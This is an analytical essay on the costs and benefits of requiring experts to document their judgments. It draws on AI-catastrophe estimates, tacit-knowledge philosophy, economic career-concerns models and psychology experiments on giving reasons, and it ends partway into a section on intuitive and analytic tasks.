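# The costs of requiring experts to document their judgments

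## What it means to require experts to document their judgments

A documentation requirement is a rule that an expert's judgment must come with a written account of its evidence and reasoning. Institutions adopt such rules when they need to estimate something they cannot measure, such as the chance of a reactor accident or the intentions of a foreign government. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made an early attempt in 1975, when it documented how it had obtained estimates from its experts and opened the process to scientific review. This revealed large differences of opinion and raised the question of how to check or combine such estimates. Intelligence agencies, climate assessors and some grant-makers have since written their own rules. An evidence record is the account these rules require, including its sources, assumptions, reasoning and any quality scores.

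Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI usually don't define the catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but sources differ on what that figure refers to. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) gives it as the chance of human extinction, *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) gives it as the chance of societal collapse, and Fortune quotes Hinton on the chance "that these things will take over". People could survive a collapse or a takeover, so the same range is being used for different outcomes.

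The deadline is no firmer. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gives "the coming decades" as the period for the 10% to 20%. In September 2026 the BBC asked Hinton about a colleague's figure of over 10% within ten years, and he called 10% not unreasonable. According to *AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of that interview, Hinton used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away and now thinks it is ten or less. He did not explain the change, and nobody can tell from the percentage whether it should have risen as the period shortened. Within days, the same account had credited the colleague's figure to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, but it belongs to Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there.

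As for the evidence, Hinton calls the estimate a "wild guess", and *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him as saying that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In 2024 Hinton explained that his own view was above 50%, and that he reached 10% to 20% by allowing for the opinions of other people he knew. His public figure therefore partly reflects other experts' opinions, and averaging it with their figures counts those opinions twice. Shared reading also leads to double counting. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had just finished reading a well-known book arguing that AI will kill everyone, says he finds it hard to separate what he has read from his own thoughts.

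### The case for a written record

An evidence record for the same 10% would define the catastrophe, give a date, name the main sources and break the figure into parts. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, did a little of this in 2023. His figure was about 20%, and its inputs included a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI or humans then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so some further consideration must bring the total down, and a reader can now ask which. When experts don't give the parts, other people have to supply them. For *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) needed the component probabilities behind experts' headline figures, but they knew of no one who had asked for them, so they filled in rough guesses.

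A record also lets other people find mistakes. In the Delphi method, a standard way of questioning expert panels, each expert submits an estimate with a written rationale, reads an anonymous summary of the responses, and is asked to revise. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts with language models and compared the results with those of human panels. In a study of ransomware attacks, they found a systematic gap. The estimates alone would have shown only the disagreement, but the rationales led them to its cause, an ambiguity in the question's assumptions. When they reworded the question, the estimates became consistent.

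Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 1% chance of being real, and that an expert is five times as likely to be alarmed if it is real than if it is not. Hearing from one alarmed expert should raise the reader's estimate to about 5%, and hearing from a second, independent one should raise it to about 20%. But if the second expert's alarm comes entirely from the book that alarmed the first, the estimate should stay at about 5%, and the reader can find this out only if the experts list their sources.

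Documentation also helps experts update their judgments, because an expert who wrote down the old evidence can see which step new evidence affects. Lorenz and Fritz reran a study of sea-level rise with observations that postdated the original panel, and these refined the estimates. This shows that a well-specified study can take in new evidence. But their panellists were language models, which can be rerun at will, so the rerun doesn't show how willing human experts would be to revisit their judgments.

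Finally, a record makes bluffing harder, because a bluffer has to invent sources that readers can check, while an informed expert need only list the ones they already have. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, based its house style on similar reasoning. Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) advises writers to indicate how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it, so that readers can work out how far to change their own minds. *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, an essay about the same organisation, recalls that in 2007 its author considered large foundations staggeringly arrogant for keeping their data and reasoning confidential. Roger Cooke, who developed a leading method for combining expert estimates, treats documentation as a condition of science. According to Research Outreach, he holds that expert judgment should face the same quality controls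 as any other data, and scrutability is the first of his principles.

In its strongest form, the argument is that readers can judge an unexplained estimate only by the expert's reputation. Reputation helps very little with AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts one researcher's estimate of 99% with another's of effectively zero. Both men have credentials, so a reader who wants to choose between them needs their reasons.

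### Three families of scheme

Pedigree scores rate how someone produced a number. A measurement scores higher than a model's output, which scores higher than an educated guess. Hinton's 10% would therefore get a low score, and readers could discount it.

Confidence ratings are labels, such as "medium confidence", that grade the evidence and agreement behind a finding. Their best-known user is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Confidence differs from probability. For example, one can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

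Tradecraft standards are the written rules by which US intelligence agencies judge how an analysis is sourced, argued and qualified. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees those agencies, sets out nine of them, including rules on describing sources and separating assumptions from information. It also prescribes terms for expressing probability. An analyst who shared Hinton's view and put it into words would have to write "very unlikely" or "highly improbable", the terms for anything from 5% to 20%. Most newspaper readers did not interpret Hinton's figure that way.

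### The suspected costs

Critics of documentation requirements suspect four costs besides time. One is defensive documentation, which means writing things down or leaving them out to protect the author from later blame rather than to inform the reader. An expert who expects a hostile inquiry may add too many caveats or leave a worrying hunch out of the file. ODNI evidently saw this danger, because its rules for US intelligence analysts tell them not to avoid difficult judgments in order to minimise the risk of being wrong.

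Box-ticking means formally meeting a requirement without doing the thinking it was meant to ensure. For example, an expert might fill in the "key assumptions" space on a form by repeating last year's assumptions without reconsidering them. ODNI also warns analysts against using boilerplate to explain why a judgment has changed or stayed the same. The presence of both warnings in the rules suggests that the people who wrote them thought these problems were likely, but it isn't evidence of how common the problems are.

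False precision is a number or score stated more finely than the evidence or the scoring method supports. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to "10%" because it sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. Axios explains that inside an AI company, the same 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A good record would make that uncertainty plain. A record that instead added a second doubtful number, such as a quality score of 2.6 out of 4, would make the estimate look more reliable.

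The remaining worry is that requiring documentation excludes tacit judgments. Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. For example, a mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail but be unable to describe the sound. If a rule admits only what people can write down, the mechanic's warning never reaches the owner. But bluffers also claim to know things they can't put into words, and an outsider may not be able to tell them from experts.

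The least disputed drawback of documenting judgments is the time it takes. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A US risk assessment of five nuclear plants took several hundred experts and multiple years. Open Philanthropy believes in openness and used to publish an in-depth write-up of most of its grants, but it later stopped doing so by default.

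### Judging the process and judging the outcome

Whether the benefits outweigh these costs depends partly on how the institution uses the record. It can evaluate experts on how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or on whether the judgment proved accurate (outcome accountability). A documentation requirement mainly serves process accountability, because the institution can't assess reasoning that wasn't written down.

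Outcome accountability has a simple recipe, which Harford takes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: tie the forecast to something objective, set a deadline and wait. The usual measure of the result is the Brier score. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. Someone who gives 10% to an event that fails to happen scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. If the event does happen, the score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. Over ten such forecasts, one of which comes true, the average is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. A forecaster who said 50% every time would average 0.25, and one who said 0% every time would average 0.10. (Some studies add the matching term for the event not happening, which doubles every score.)

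Waiting to see what happens is not a satisfactory way to test forecasts of human extinction, as Harford notes. Even if the deadline passes safely, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, and we couldn't tell from one quiet decade which forecaster understood the danger. Tetlock is now part of a project that also forecasts smaller AI disasters, starting from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, which people can observe. That helps if skill at forecasting small disasters carries over to large ones, but it may not.

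So for the largest risks an institution has to rely on process, and somebody has to grade the records. The degree to which different raters give the same item the same score is called inter-rater reliability, and researchers often measure it with the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form, the ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. If those differences contribute a variance of 3 and disagreement among raters contributes 1, the ICC is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Perfect agreement gives 1. With an ICC near zero, a record's grade depends mostly on who read it. A high ICC doesn't guarantee good grading, since raters can agree because they share a bias, such as favoring long bibliographies.

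### Change in judgment and selection effect

Suppose an institution asks ten experts to estimate the probability of some catastrophe. Five say 2% and five say 20%, for an average of 11%. The institution then requires the experts to document their judgments, and the published average drops to 5%.

The five worried experts may have written out their reasons, found them weaker than they had thought, and lowered their estimates to 8%. This would be a change in judgment, in which the requirement alters what experts believe. Alternatively, four of the five may have withdrawn because they could not write an acceptable record, leaving six experts who also average 5%. This would be a selection effect, in which the requirement alters whose estimates appear but not what any expert believes. Readers see the same fall in the published average in both cases, but a selection effect shows them only which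 experts could write an acceptable record, while a change in judgment may teach them something about the catastrophe.

The dispute over Hinton's 10% figure shows how easily this could happen. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the figure was "not grounded on science", Scribner reports, and asked people to be evidence-based. If newspapers made that a rule, Hinton might build a fuller argument and perhaps change his number in the process. He might equally stop giving a number and stay just as worried.

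Selection would not always remove the alarming estimates either. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Requiring experts to engage with that research might therefore exclude the less worried ones, whereas accepting only measurements would probably exclude the more worried.

Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event began, its audience gave an average probability of 50.5% for AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%, with a median of 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to differences in wording and the two years between the surveys. Asking the audience again after the event can measure changes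 in judgment, if the comparison includes only people who answer both times.

As Hinton's 2024 remark illustrates, an expert can hold one estimate privately and publish another. To outsiders, a number adjusted to satisfy a rule looks like a change of mind. To tell the two apart, researchers need every expert's private estimate, including those of experts who would rather drop out than document their judgments. Researchers can come close to this with an experiment that assigns the requirement at random and collects an answer from everyone, but usually not by comparing what experts published before and after a new rule.

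## Why stating reasons might change or exclude a judgment

The philosophical case against documentation requirements begins with tacit knowledge, such as a mechanic's ability to hear that an engine is failing. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that people must be able to exercise at least some skills without first consulting a rule. If doing anything intelligently required consulting a rule first, people would need a second rule to consult the first one intelligently, because they can choose the wrong rule or misapply the right one. They would then need a third rule for the second, and so on, and would never act. So knowing how to do something can't consist only of knowing facts about it.

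Ryle's regress concerns what a skilled person does while performing, but experts usually write the record afterwards, so the regress doesn't settle much about documentation. Someone who drives without consulting any rules might still write a good driving manual. Critics of documentation also need to claim that experts respond to some things they can't put into words even later.

Nguyen (2022), in *Transparency is Surveillance*, takes that claim from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that beginners follow simple rules and leave them behind as they gain experience. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is ailing from its skin tone, movement and eye contact together. If she may act only on reasons she can spell out, she can't use that ability and has to reason like a beginner. Dreyfus's critics objected that experts can explain much of what they do. Nguyen accepts this,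 because the argument works as long as some important part of expertise stays tacit.

### Writing for an audience

Even reasons that experts can put into words may change when other people are going to read them. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from a series of BBC lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that deception destroys trust, which secrecy often doesn't do. Publishing everything can therefore make matters worse, because people who know that the public will read what they write may "massage the truth". Head teachers and employers, for example, may write references so bland that the reader learns nothing from them. O'Neill also describes professionals who have less time for patients and pupils because they are compiling evidence to protect themselves against complaints, including far-fetched ones.

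Her evidence for this is mostly what professionals report about their own work. She adds that reports of mistrust grew in the same years that audits multiplied, but that is weak evidence by her own account, since she argues in the same lectures that polls are a poor guide to how much people actually trust.

Nguyen reads O'Neill as claiming that experts will invent reasons for public use and go on deciding exactly as before. O'Neill's own wording is milder, since she writes of massaging and evasion. Nguyen's own argument is stronger than either, and it has four steps:

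1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts can't follow many of the reasons that experts act on.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give justifications that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and also what they do.

Nguyen calls this the epistemic intrusion argument. It depends mostly on the claim that non-experts can't follow expert reasons, which is true in two ways. Some reasons are explicit but take training to assess, such as a statistician's grounds for suspecting that a researcher ran many analyses and reported only the most favourable one. Other reasons are tacit, like the paediatrician's.

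How far the distortion goes depends on how closely overseers can check the stated reasons. If they have to take an expert's word, a doctor can decide on instinct and then enter a reason that fits the official criteria, which Nguyen calls deception. If they can check the reasons, experts have to choose among options they can defend, although they can still use their full expertise to make that choice. Some experts come to adopt the defensible reasons as their own and decide by them, which Nguyen calls guidance. When the judgment is a risk estimate, an invented reason makes the record false but doesn't change the estimate. Experts who publish only defensible estimates create a selection effect, and for those who learn to think only in defensible terms, the judgment itself changes.

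Nguyen's example closest to a documentation requirement comes from the historian Theodore Porter. For over a century, the US Army Corps of Engineers chose its projects by weighing many kinds of value qualitatively. When members of Congress began accusing it of favouring some places over others, it defended itself with cost-benefit analyses. The engineers came to rely mainly on these analyses, which tend to leave out whatever has no price.

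A public measure can guide people's judgments without penalties. Nguyen observes that scholars chase a public citation score at universities that don't reward it. In a study of American law schools, administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other loyalties, but within a decade most seemed to treat the ranking as the goal.

These cases show that outside scrutiny can change how experts reason, but not how much worse their decisions became. Nguyen doesn't compare the Corps's projects from before and after the scrutiny, for example, and some of the accusations of favouritism may have been fair. Most of the cases also involve scores and targets. Nguyen expects a demand for reasons to be more intrusive than a demand for results, because overseers then inspect the thinking as well, but a record in free prose may leave an expert more room than a ranking does. Nguyen isn't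 calling for secrecy, and thinks close scrutiny is justified despite its drawbacks when the stakes are high and corruption is likely.

### When the readers are experts too

The first readers of an evidence record are often other specialists. This fits O'Neill's view that professionals should give their accounts to people with the time and experience to assess them. Nguyen calls this the gentlest form of surveillance. The epistemic intrusion argument is much weaker when readers share the author's training, because they can follow the explicit reasons. It still applies to some extent, because a chemist in one subfield is partly an outsider in the next, and because busy experts take shortcuts. A scientist who has become a chief executive may have the background to evaluate the research department's work but not the time.

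Nguyen has a separate argument that applies even to expert readers. Some reasons, which Nguyen calls intimate reasons, carry their full force only for people who share a certain experience. A group that has to justify itself to outsiders will come under pressure to hide such reasons or stop using them. Nguyen saw this happen when the staff of a university's LGBTQ+ support programme asked for a space open only to LGBTQ+ students. The administrators minimally understood the case for it, but they gave it far less weight than the staff did and saw the space mainly as discrimination. Something would be lost even between two anthropology departments with identical specialities, because their histories and shared understandings would differ. Similarly, a safety team that has lived through a near-accident may take a small warning sign more seriously than equally qualified engineers elsewhere, and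 may be unable to convey why in writing.

Nguyen's view of expert readers is a little too hopeful when applied to written records. A second paediatrician can assess an explicit reason better than a layperson can, but if the first one can't say what she saw, her colleague has no reason to assess. At most, he can recognise the kind of experience that "the baby looked wrong" refers to and give it some weight. It therefore matters a lot whether the rule lets experts record a hunch, labelled as one.

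### Reasons as commitments, and records as ritual

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued in the 1995 article "Giving Reasons" that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If a reviewer rejects a study because it had only forty participants, she commits herself, at least provisionally, to a rule about studies she hasn't seen. If she accepts another study of the same size next month, she owes people an explanation. This argument doesn't depend on experts having tacit knowledge or on readers being ignorant. Schauer was writing about law, where juries, for instance, usually return verdicts without giving reasons.

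Stating reasons can also change estimates. An expert might put the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant at 20% and give high staff turnover as the reason. She then has to give similar figures for other plants with high turnover or say what makes this one different. If she can't, she may lower the estimate. That could be an improvement, since she has found an inconsistency in her own views. But if the figure came from an unusual combination of facts that no general reason captures, lowering it discards information. It would be easier for her to cite "a range of organisational factors", which fills the space on the form but commits her to almost nothing.

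Whether anyone objects to such an entry depends on what the reviewers look for. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described auditing as a ritual in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can seldom inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's systems for controlling it. Managers then build systems that are easy to audit, and everyone is reassured whether or not the work has improved. O'Neill borrows Power's phrase "audit explosion" for the spread of these methods from finance to schools, hospitals and universities. Reviewers of evidence records could easily do the same, checking only that the expert has completed every section. In later work, Power argued that professionals under this kind of scrutiny become preoccupied with the risks to their own reputations, at the expense of the risks they are supposed to assess.

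### The career-concerns model

Economists have a formal model in which experts have career concerns, meaning that they care about their reputation for ability, usually because their future jobs depend on it. Employers can't see ability, so they infer it from what they can see.

In Bengt Holmström's version, an expert chooses how hard to work, and the results depend on ability, effort and luck. Good results raise the employer's opinion of the expert's ability, so the expert has a reason to make an effort. The employer expects this and allows for it, so the effort fools nobody, but an expert who slacked off would look less able than they are. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, give the condition for the chosen level of effort, a:

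g′(a) = β·h/(k + h) + β²·h/(k + 2h) + β³·h/(k + 3h) + …

The left-hand side is the burden of a little more effort, and the right-hand side is the resulting gain in future reputation. β is a discount factor, h measures how precisely results reveal ability, and k measures how precisely the employer already knows it. If h and k are both 1, the fraction in the first term equals 1/2. If closer observation raises h to 3, the fraction rises to 3/4, and the expert works harder. If the expert is a veteran whose ability the employer already knows well, so that k is 9 and h is 1, the fraction is only 1/10, because new results do little to change the employer's opinion. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics, but the results stayed qualitatively the same. For someone who estimates risks, effort mostly means gathering and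 studying evidence, which supporters of documentation hope to encourage.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, leaves effort out and asks what experts do with information they already have. The paper's simplest example is abstract, but it can be retold with engineers inspecting machines. Half of all machines have a fault, and half of all engineers are good. A good engineer always detects a fault when there is one, but gets a random reading from a sound machine. A bad engineer gets random readings from every machine. The engineers don't know which kind they are. The employer hears each verdict and later learns whether the machine was faulty.

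If the engineers report their readings honestly, the employer should use these probabilities that an engineer is good:

| Verdict | Machine had a fault | Machine was sound |
|---|---|---|
| "Fault" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Sound" | 0 | 1/2 |

An engineer whose reading indicates a sound machine still faces a 1/3 chance that it has a fault. An honest verdict gives the engineer an expected reputation of (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1/3. Reporting a fault gives (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 5/9, so the engineer does better by lying. Honest reporting therefore breaks down, and in equilibrium the verdicts don't depend on the readings. They are right half the time, and the employer learns nothing about which engineers are good. If the employer saw only whether each decision turned out well, and not what the engineer had decided, engineers would do best by following their readings and would be right 5/8 of the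 time.

Economists call this conformity, by which they mean giving the verdict that observers expect from an able expert. It doesn't have to involve agreeing with colleagues or playing down a danger. In this example, the expert is tempted to raise a false alarm.

Only the fear of being proved wrong keeps experts from conforming. Suppose that good engineers are also better with sound machines, and wrongly detect a fault in just one out of five. If the employer will learn the truth, an engineer with a "sound" reading can expect a reputation of 44% from reporting it honestly and 39% from falsely reporting a fault, so the engineer does better by being honest. If the truth will never come out, the honest report still leads to 44%, but reporting a fault leads to 55%. Prat proves more generally that when outcomes become harder to observe, the amount of scrutiny an employer can give an expert's choices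 while keeping the expert honest never rises, and may fall.

All this applies to experts who are unsure of their own ability. Hansen and colleagues explain in their review of the theory that experts who know how good they are may exaggerate their disagreements to look confident, and that being observed strengthens this tendency too. Their own data, from US Federal Reserve meetings, contain signs of both extra effort and conformity. How forecasters are judged also matters. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) found that forecasters whose readers expect honesty shade their numbers toward the prior average, while contests with a single prize push forecasts too far apart.

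*Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) models experts who want to appear well informed and can send any message, however detailed. In equilibrium, they send at most two different messages, so they can credibly convey which way their information points but not how strong it is. If that carries over to evidence records, a finer scale or a longer questionnaire won't by itself reveal how strongly an expert's evidence supports an estimate.

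These models may not apply fully to documented judgments, because none of them includes a written account of reasons. Prat models an employer who sees what the expert decided, and readers of a published estimate usually know that much already. An employer who could also inspect the engineer's raw sensor data would catch the lie, but one who saw only an explanation the engineer wrote after settling on the verdict would not. So a record can prevent conformity as well as cause it, depending on how much of the record its author controls.

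### When an intuition deserves trust

The main reply to the critics is that excluding a judgment is a loss only if the judgment was good. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitive skill of professionals, came from rival traditions but agreed on how to evaluate an intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that anyone doing so should consider how predictable the environment is and what opportunity the person had to learn its regularities. In practice, such an opportunity means plenty of similar cases and prompt, clear feedback.

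The paediatrician does well on both counts. Illness in babies follows patterns, and she usually finds out within days whether she was right. Someone who predicts wars between great powers has seen very few cases and may wait decades to find out. The forecaster may feel just as sure as the paediatrician, so readers can't use confidence to tell trained intuition from untrained. This narrows Nguyen's complaint but doesn't refute it, because Nguyen's best examples come from medicine and teaching, where experts get a good deal of feedback. Nguyen also acknowledges that bias thrives in the same unspoken judgments as skill.

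Other evidence suggests that unspoken judgment can disappoint even when experts get feedback. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies comparing the predictions of clinicians and other professionals with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as whether a patient would recover or a parolee would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well, and later reviews have mostly agreed. What the professionals sensed but couldn't put into a formula seldom made their predictions better than the rule's.

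Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might correctly predict that a certain man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A broken leg is easy to write down, so an expert who has a good reason of this kind for departing from the formula loses nothing by having to state it, though the example is sometimes used to defend expert intuition.

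Meehl's findings don't show that explaining a judgment improves it. Researchers had tested his statistical rules against recorded outcomes, but nobody has tested a typical written rationale that way. An expert who writes a careful rationale may be no more accurate than before, or even less accurate, and experiments are needed to find out.

### Events that happen once

An institution that sees many outcomes can decide whether to trust a hunch without hearing any reasons for it. A garage owner, for example, could count how often the mechanic's warnings come true. Nguyen makes a similar point about "litmus tests", which are successes that laypeople can recognise. People can see that a bridge has stayed up without understanding engineering.

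When a type of catastrophe has never happened, nobody has had the chance to learn from a series of cases, so no one's intuition about its overall probability meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Statisticians also have no outcomes with which to build or test one of Meehl's rules. If experts can't articulate their judgment either, readers have no way to check it. Readers still can't compare a documented estimate with outcomes, but they can look up its sources, redo its arithmetic and dispute its assumptions. This advantage is limited, because an argument can pass all of those checks and still leave out the consideration that matters most. The temptation Prat describes, to write whatever an able expert is supposed to write, is also strongest here, since no outcome is likely to come in time to embarrass the author.

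Still, not every hunch should be discarded. Readers have no reason to rely on an intuition that fails these conditions, but the failure isn't evidence that the intuition is false. The hunch may also concern a part of the problem that recurs. An engineer who has repaired hundreds of cooling systems has had a lot of feedback about cooling systems and none about meltdowns. If she says that a particular cooling system worries her but can't explain why, her colleagues should probably inspect it. They have much less reason to listen if she says, also without explanation, that the plant has a 5% chance of melting down.

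Nguyen borrows the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea that laypeople can trust theoretical physicists indirectly, because they can see that bridges and aeroplanes stay up, and the engineers trust materials scientists, who trust applied physicists, who trust the theorists. For an unprecedented catastrophe, a chain like this can reach the specialists in each component, but not anyone with a record of getting the total right. A rule meant to preserve tacit knowledge could therefore have experts state what exactly a hunch is about, and how often they have found out whether similar hunches were correct. The engineer can do both even if she can't say what is bothering her about the cooling system.

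## Laboratory experiments on explaining a judgment

Psychologists test whether explaining a judgment changes it by asking some people for their reasons and not asking others. Everyone has to make the judgment, so a difference between the groups normally reflects a change in judgment and not a selection effect. Giving reasons made judgments worse in some experiments and better in others, and made no difference to accuracy in one careful pair of experiments.

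### Jam, basketball and bank robbers

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed with the experts less than students who didn't. In the version of the task that Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe, the comparison group also writes reasons, but for choosing a college major. The experimenters then discard what both groups wrote, and someone who doesn't know which group a student belongs to collects the ratings anonymously. These students have no reader to please, so the scrutiny that worries O'Neill and Nguyen can't explain the effect. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. A student might mark a jam down for its lumps because lumps are easy to write about.

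Wilson and Schooler also studied 243 students choosing college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither, and the students who evaluated every attribute did worst. Evaluating all the attributes made the courses seem more alike. This gives some reason to doubt that a longer form would produce better judgments.

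But a student who comes to like a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a factual mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude isn't harmful in itself and that the new attitude might be better informed, but they think such changes can be for the worse because people often form satisfactory preferences when left to themselves. Experts may also be less vulnerable than students, since Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) reports research in which giving reasons didn't distort experts' feelings in the same way. This is a difficulty for Dreyfus's view, since experts should have the most tacit knowledge to lose.

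Predictions of basketball games are a better test because they can be clearly wrong. Significance's *basketball bracket*, an article about betting on the US college championship, describes an experiment that Halberstadt and Levine published in 1999. Self-identified basketball experts predicted the eight games of one round in 1995 and 1996. Those told to analyse each game and list three reasons got 65.2% right, while those told to use their gut feelings got 70.4%. Over eight games, that is 5.2 correct picks against 5.6. Both groups did worse than they would have by picking the betting market's favourites, which won 78.1% of the time.

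The comparison group had instructions to avoid drawn-out analysis, so part of the gap could come from a benefit of going with one's gut rather than from harm done by listing reasons. Halberstadt and Levine suggested that listing reasons brings specific facts to mind, and that these crowd out base rates, such as how often a team usually wins. Tina Kiesler's team found that the most knowledgeable fans were the worst at picking winners and paid too little attention to base rates, which the team could tell because it had asked the fans for their reasons. So even if writing down reasons makes a forecast slightly worse, a reader can use the reasons to see what went wrong with it.

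The best-known evidence of harm comes from memory for faces, which people can often recognise but not describe. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then described the robber while others listed US states and capitals. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a lineup. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to identify him, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

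In *Registered Replication Report* (2014), Alogna and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories, using plans fixed in advance. Describing the robber reduced correct identifications by 4 percentage points when people described him straight after the video and saw the lineup 20 minutes later. The reduction was 16 points when they waited 20 minutes, described him and went straight to the lineup. *Turning the Lens* (Schooler, 2014) explains that the team had planned to run only one version. Schooler had approved the plan without noticing that its timing differed from the original experiment's, and the team added a round with the original timing before analysing any results.

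The effect is therefore real, but smaller than the original study suggested and very sensitive to timing. One of the 1990 experiments found a 22-point gap with roughly the timing that later produced a gap of 4. Schooler thinks small samples, in which luck can inflate a result, could explain much of the drop, though he suspects there may be another cause too. The type of error also changed. In the replications, describing the robber made people more likely to say wrongly that he wasn't in the lineup, but not more likely to pick an innocent person. They may have become more cautious instead of losing the memory. Describing someone can even help, as *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* points out.

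These results apply most directly to judgments like the paediatrician's, which depend on taking in a whole pattern at a glance. As a precaution, an institution that relies on such judgments could ask for the verdict before the reasons. Verbal overshadowing is weaker evidence about the effects of documenting risk estimates, such as the chance of a nuclear accident, because few people make those estimates in the way they recognise a face.

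### Reasons against one's own answer

The main evidence of benefit concerns calibration. People are well calibrated if 90% of the things they call 90% likely turn out to be true. In typical studies of general knowledge, only about 75% of the answers people call 90% likely are right, and about 20% of the answers they call certain are wrong.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people look for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen and neglect other evidence. They gave 73 volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Each person answered ten questions in the ordinary way and estimated the probability that each answer was right. For another ten, they first filled in a table of reasons for and against each possible answer and rated each reason's strength. This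 took about three minutes a question and markedly improved their calibration. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at 90% or more.

The instructions allowed people to record vague memories and gut feelings as reasons. Everyone had answered the ordinary questions first, so practice might have explained the improvement, but a second experiment with 200 people showed no sign of steady improvement from one set of questions to the next.

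In that experiment, people chose an answer before writing anything. One group then wrote a reason supporting the answer, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Only the second group improved significantly. Supporting reasons made no difference, probably because people think of those anyway. Writing both kinds helped slightly at most, and Koriat and colleagues noticed that this group's opposing reasons often only qualified the supporting ones. A form with separate boxes for evidence for and against a judgment could easily produce the same token caveats.

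The improvement was modest. Koriat and colleagues measured calibration by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right. Across all three groups, this fell from about 0.015 on ordinary questions to about 0.011 on questions for which participants wrote reasons. The typical gap, calculated as the square root of that average, fell from about 12 percentage points to a little over 10. The group that wrote only opposing reasons presumably improved more, because the average includes the people whose supporting reasons had no effect.

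Writing an opposing reason was also hard. Of the 66 people who had to do it, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. This introduced a small selection effect, but it didn't create the improvement, which remained significant with the 11 included. At the same rate, an institution that rejected such records would lose one expert in six.

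Koriat's results have replicated less well than verbal overshadowing. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, call the results promising but cite two later studies that had trouble reproducing them. Their own two experiments reduced overconfidence with a different method, in which people judged the probability of each answer separately, as if it were the only one on offer. This suggests that the useful part of Koriat's procedure may have been getting people to consider the other answer seriously, which writing down a reason doesn't guarantee.

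### Intuitive and analytic tasks

Explaining a judgment may hurt when the task calls for intuition and help when it calls for analysis. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested both kinds of task in one laboratory study. Thinking explicitly about reasons lowered the quality of judgments on the intuitive task and raised it on the analytic one.

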